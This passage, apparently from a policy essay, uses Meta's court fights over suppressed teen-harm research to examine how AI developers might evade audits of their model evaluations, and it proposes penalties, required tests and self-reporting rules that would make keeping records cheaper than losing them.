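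A second former researcher, Savage (2025), told senators that Meta's lawyers had banned certain topics, whereas real quality control would have meant advising on how to study them. She collected evidence from public app reviews because she was blocked from doing original research on harm to children in virtual reality.

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Meta replied that the allegations were "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, since early 2022. That is good evidence that research continued, but we can't tell from it how many proposals Meta rejected or which questions it removed from the studies it approved. An auditor would want a list of the rejected proposals and the removed questions.

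Courts have since disagreed about four internal documents from 2022 and 2023. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Williams of Washington, D.C., noted that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research on harm to teenagers while the company was already facing lawsuits on the subject. Privilege doesn't protect advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to think this advice did, but she did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta called the advice routine and denied that anyone had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). In July 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn her orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

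A federal court in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that Meta still had versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice. Anyone could compare them, so the court found that no evidence had been destroyed. It let Meta keep the advice private but ordered it to hand over the earlier versions. The ruling gives companies a good reason to keep their drafts, but it doesn't address studies that lawyers stop before anyone writes a first version.

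More evidence emerged in August 2026, when California and other states took Meta to trial. In a July 2023 chat, an Instagram design director complained that lawyers had cut figures on teenagers' exposure to harmful content from a presentation to executives. "At this point I feel we are purposefully omitting stats," he wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). Meta settled for $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

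Meta was dealing with leaks and lawsuits, not a scheduled audit, and these put far more money at stake than most audits would. Still, if the allegations are true, a company that expected outsiders to read its research cared more about limiting what they would find than about accuracy.

### Could later audits make reporting worse?

An AI developer might do the same by running fewer tests. Suppose a hacking test costs $200,000 and is worth $3 million to the developer, because it could reveal a flaw that is cheaper to fix early. The test also has a 10% chance of an alarming result, which would cost the developer $50 million in extra safeguards and lost sales if it became public. A developer that could bury a bad result would run the test. If it expects an auditor to expose the result, the risk adds an expected cost of $5 million, which is more than the test is worth. The prospect of an audit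 then prevents a misstatement, but nobody, including the developer, learns from the test whether the model is dangerous.

The risk that audits will discourage testing is greatest for tests that can only bring bad news. Engineers need to know how well a model writes code in order to improve and sell it, so an audit won't stop them from measuring that. They have less commercial reason to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

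Developers could also make vaguer claims. A developer that saw METR hold Anthropic to the number in its August 2026 report might leave such numbers out of its own reports. Redactions can hide the evidence behind a claim.

A narrow definition can be as misleading as a vague one. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified at the August trial that Meta's executives preferred to discuss "prevalence", which counted only violations of the company's own policies. The Los Angeles Times reported that his team had found 100 to 400 times as much harm as that measure captured. A prevalence figure could match the company's files perfectly and still mislead readers. An auditor of AI evaluations should therefore check what counts as a "successful attack" as well as how many there were.

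A third way to frustrate an auditor is to route testing through lawyers. Attorney-client privilege covers communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so an ordinary run log doesn't become confidential because a lawyer was copied on the email. But if lawyers commission a test to prepare for a lawsuit, the results may get some protection. It is also tempting to claim privilege too broadly, because outsiders can't check a claim without seeing the document. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents, according to *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026). The plaintiffs had pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

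Business groups argue that piercing attorney-client privilege would backfire. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that lawyers routinely warn employees against loose wording, such as presenting one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. If such advice could later become evidence, companies might stop asking for it. The worry is fair, but an auditor of AI evaluations needs the test plans, logs and drafts, and rarely needs the legal advice. A developer can hand over those records while keeping its conversations with lawyers private.

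### Making it cheaper to keep records than to lose them

The simplest way to prevent missing tests is to require a minimum set. In the hacking example, skipping the test saved the developer $2.2 million on average, so a fine slightly above that would deter skipping it if everyone could see that a required test was missing. Deterring a developer from hiding a result takes a much larger sanction because an auditor often won't find it. Fixed lists go out of date, and a developer could run each test badly, so someone independent would have to revise the list and set standards for effort.

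Developers also need a safe way to admit mistakes, because very few would do so if they still faced the full $157 million sanction. Under the weak regime, correcting an error soon after release benefits the developer only if it costs less than about $20 million in total. If the embarrassment alone costs $5 million, the penalty for admitting the error has to stay below about $15 million, or about a tenth of the full sanction.

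But generous treatment of self-reported errors could encourage a developer to publish an inflated score, launch successfully and then pretend to discover the error six weeks later. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits similar abuse by setting conditions for leniency. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and before the government or anyone else would have found it, and fixes it promptly. Repeat offenders don't qualify, and the agency can still take back whatever the company gained from the violation. An AI regulator could copy all of these conditions, although it would be hard to work out how many sales came from one inflated score.

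Finally, the penalty for missing records should depend on how much they could change the reported result. A flat fine of $1 million is too much for one corrupted transcript and far too little for nine missing runs. Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 75 of 100 tasks, but the developer can't produce transcripts for 14 of the reported successes. The auditor can conclude only that the true score is between 61 and 75. If the developer is advertising the model's ability, it should have to publish 61. If only two transcripts are missing, the same rule gives 73, so an honest developer that lost them to a faulty hard drive is penalized very little.

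The rule is reversed for claims of safety. If the card reports that the model failed 14 dangerous tasks and those transcripts are missing, the auditor should count the tasks as successes. If that pushes the score over a threshold for costly safeguards, the developer would have to adopt them or rerun the test with an outsider watching. A rerun might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so a developer that lost its records by accident has a cheap alternative to the safeguards. A developer that destroyed them to hide a bad result would probably get the same result again, if it still had the original model.
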